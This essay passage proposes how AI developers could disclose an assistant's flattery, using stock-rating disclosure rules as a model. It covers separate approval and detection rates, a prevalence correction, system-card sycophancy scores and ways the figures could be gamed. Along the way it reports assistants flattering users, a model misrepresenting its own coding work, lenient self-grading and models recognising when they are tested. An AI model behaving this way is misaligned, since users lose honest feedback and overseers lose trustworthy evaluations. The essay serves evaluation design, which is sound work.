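A high share of buy ratings is also ambiguous, because the broker may be generous or may mostly cover good companies. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, examined 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011. They found that when a broker began covering a company with a buy rating, returns tended to be better if buys made up a larger share of the broker's ratings overall. They concluded that brokers with many buys had largely chosen better companies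 to cover, which is equivalent to a high base rate of good drafts.

The second disclosure, about banking clients, was a better guide to bias. When a larger share of a broker's buy-rated companies were clients, its upgrades to buy were less profitable and its earnings forecasts were less accurate. Investors could therefore learn more from how a broker's ratings varied with its reasons to please the companies than from how often it said buy. The equivalent disclosure for an assistant would show how its verdicts on the same draft vary with what the user hopes to hear.

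### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

Investors can eventually check a stock recommendation against the share price, but most drafts have no comparable outcome. To check whether an assistant was right to approve a draft, a developer would have to rely on faults planted in the draft or on the judgment of outside editors.

Brokers also choose from much the same market, which is why comparing their shares of "buy" recommendations can work. But users bring different work to an assistant, so an announced approval rate of 90% would mean different things for a strong writer and a weak one.

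Assistants also differ from analysts in whom they flatter. Analysts please the companies they rate, and investors bear the cost. An assistant flatters the same writer who relies on its praise. Small investors failed to discount ratings of companies they had no part in running, so writers may find it even harder to discount praise for their own novels.

### Which figures would help

The two essential figures are the share of sound work that the assistant approves and the share of faulty work that it detects. A developer would need to report both for each kind of task and each version of the model, since either can change without the other. It should also report them for short and long conversations, with and without memory, and with and without cues such as "I'm really proud of this". Here are some invented figures for one version of an assistant:

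| Task and setting | Sound work approved | Faulty work detected | Chance that approved work is sound, if 70% of all work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking dates, no cue | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Judging an essay's argument, no cue | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| Judging an essay's argument, proud user | 97% | 35% | 78% |
| The same, after forty messages | 98% | 20% | 74% |

A proud writer in a long conversation could see from the last row that the assistant's approval adds only four points to the 70% they started with. Without the breakdown, the writer might have relied on the figure that applies to dates.

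An overall disagreement rate would hide all this. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests, of which 200 are factual claims and 800 are essays. If it objects to half the claims and none of the essays, its disagreement rate is 10%, but users can't learn anything about an essay from its approval. The rate also depends on the quality of what users submit, so it can change when the assistant hasn't. The assistant in the second row of the table would object to about 22% of essays if 70% were sound, and to about 33% if weaker writers joined and only half were sound.

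Producing a detailed breakdown would take less work than it sounds. Five tasks, three conversation lengths and four kinds of cue make 60 combinations. The developer could reuse 100 sound and 100 faulty drafts for every combination within a task, so it would need 1,000 drafts and 12,000 verdicts. With 100 faulty drafts in each combination, a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

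The developer should also explain the rates in terms users can understand. Chen and Chen found evidence that investors didn't fully understand the percentages brokers disclosed. A note beside the verdict could give the figures as counts. For the third row, it might read, "If 70 of 100 essays are sound, this assistant approves 68 of those and 20 of the 30 faulty ones."

### Working back from the approval rate

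With the two rates, a developer can also estimate how much of its users' work is sound. The assistant approves some sound work and some faulty work, so

approval rate = true share × sound-item approval rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − detection rate)

where the true share is the base rate. Rearranging gives

true share = (approval rate + detection rate − 1) / (sound-item approval rate + detection rate − 1)

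Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges.

Suppose an assistant approves 90% of all the work it sees, and has the rates of 96% and 25% used earlier for judges of program feedback. Then

true share = (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21 ≈ 71%

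So 29% of the work is faulty, but the assistant objects to only 10%. At these rates, the approval rate overstates the quality of the work unless at least about 95% of it is sound.

The formula works only if the sound-item approval rate and the detection rate add up to more than one. If they add up to exactly one, the denominator is zero, because the assistant approves sound and faulty work at the same rate. Users then can't use its approvals to estimate how much of the work is sound, however much data they have.

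A poor critic comes close to that limit. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the approval rate nearly five times as large, so a single user can't sensibly apply the formula to a short record. With nineteen approvals out of twenty, the formula estimates the true share at 95%. With eighteen, the estimate falls to 71%, and with seventeen, to 48%. Even a user who knew both rates exactly would need about 780 verdicts to estimate the true share to within ten percentage points.

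A developer has plenty of verdicts but must estimate the two rates from work that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that a developer with unlimited verdicts from this assistant would need about 2,400 labelled items, half of them sound, to estimate the true share to within five points. If the assistant approved 90% of sound work and detected 70% of faults, about 540 would be enough. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten items of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most.

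They also show that, unlike some alternatives, this estimate remains unbiased when the labelled work differs from the work under test in certain ways, such as containing a different proportion of sound work. But the two rates must be the same for both sets of work. If the faults in users' work were harder to spot than those in the labelled set, and the assistant detected only 15% of them, the true share in the example would be 45%, not 71%.

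### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a score for sycophancy, which it defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". To produce the score, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the result. The score for Mythos 5.1 is an average over about 4,100 sessions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its previous models.

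A user couldn't tell from this score what the model's approval of a draft is worth. The score measures excess, so it doesn't separate approval of sound work from approval of faulty work. Anthropic also scores every session for sycophancy, including those that give the model little opportunity to flatter anyone. If a tenth of the sessions invited flattery, and a model scored 6 out of 10 in those and 1 in the rest, its average would be only 1.5. Anthropic warns that such scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models.

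The same applies to reported improvements. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a page of notes on the company's figures, three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Even with a drop that large, a user would still need to know how many faulty drafts the newer models approve.

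Anthropic does publish a useful complement to sycophancy scores, a score for "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than its predecessor, Mythos 5. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more wet-blanket behaviour. These models may have become better at recognising weak work, or they may have become less encouraging about all work. Separate approval rates for sound and faulty drafts would show which.

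The September card lists other limits. Most of the scenarios are simulated and in English, and very long conversations get less coverage. The judge was Mythos 5, so one Anthropic model was grading another. Anthropic separately found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which would be a concern if the company used it to judge later models.

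OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety points, none of which concerns sycophancy. It does report tests of whether the model misleads users about its own work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit this behavior, Astra misrepresented what it had done about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful to know, but an assistant can be truthful about its own work and still flatter users about theirs. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. Similarly, a published detection rate could overstate or understate how often an assistant catches faults in ordinary use, depending on how hard the planted faults were to detect.

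Outsiders can run some of these tests. Anthropic has open-sourced Petri, an automated audit tool, so anyone with access to several models can compare their sycophancy scores. A tester could also write scenarios with sound and faulty drafts and count how many of each a model approves, which would come closer to what users need.

Official disclosure rules for AI seem to focus on other matters. Anthropic's card mentions two, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in connection with systemic risks. Those risks seem unlikely to include a flattering verdict on someone's novel. A more specific requirement could resemble the stock-rating rule, which specified exactly which percentages to publish, how recent they had to be, and that they appear, or at least be signposted, on the front page.

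### How developers could game the figures

A target for overall disagreement would be the easiest to game. An assistant could meet it by objecting to an essay's commas while praising its argument. Publishing the two rates separately would help, because needless objections to sound drafts would lower the first rate. Testers should also count a fault as detected only if the assistant identifies that fault, and should decide before testing what counts as approval. Kadan and colleagues found that many brokers replaced five grades with three after the reforms. A developer could similarly make its figures look better by no longer counting "promising, with some reservations" as approval.

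A developer could still raise the detection rate without improving the assistant, by testing it on more obvious faults. Suppose an assistant catches 95% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones. If half the faults in the test are obvious, its detection rate is 52.5%. If nine in ten are obvious, the rate is 86.5%. Users who relied on the higher figure would trust the assistant's approval too much. Publishing separate rates for obvious and subtle faults would prevent this, provided that someone other than the developer sorted the faults.

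Another risk is that a developer who knows which drafts the test contains could train the assistant to spot those particular faults. The usual remedy is a hidden test set, and OpenAI's card describes something close to it. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training was complete. In its tests of resistance to malicious prompts, half the prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Someone testing an assistant's praise could similarly commission new drafts, with new kinds of fault, for each release.

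Keeping the drafts secret doesn't help if the developer can test on them repeatedly. Suppose it has ten versions of an assistant that all detect 60% of faults. It tests each on 100 hidden faulty drafts and releases the one with the best result. By luck alone, that result will average about 68%. The tester should measure the chosen version again on drafts that weren't used to choose it.

An assistant may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though the company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. A draft with one neat fault and no earlier conversations behind it might be easy to recognise as a test. Independent testers could make their tests less obvious by using ordinary accounts with memory on, mixing the test drafts with everyday requests, and submitting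 them over several weeks. This would also test the product people use, including the developer's standing instructions.

The testers need protection from the pressures that affected analysts. A testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to choose easy faults. Rule 2711 barred investment bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay. It let companies check the facts in parts of a report before publication, but not see the rating or the summary. Under similar terms, a developer could point out that a supposedly faulty draft was sound, but could not negotiate the score.
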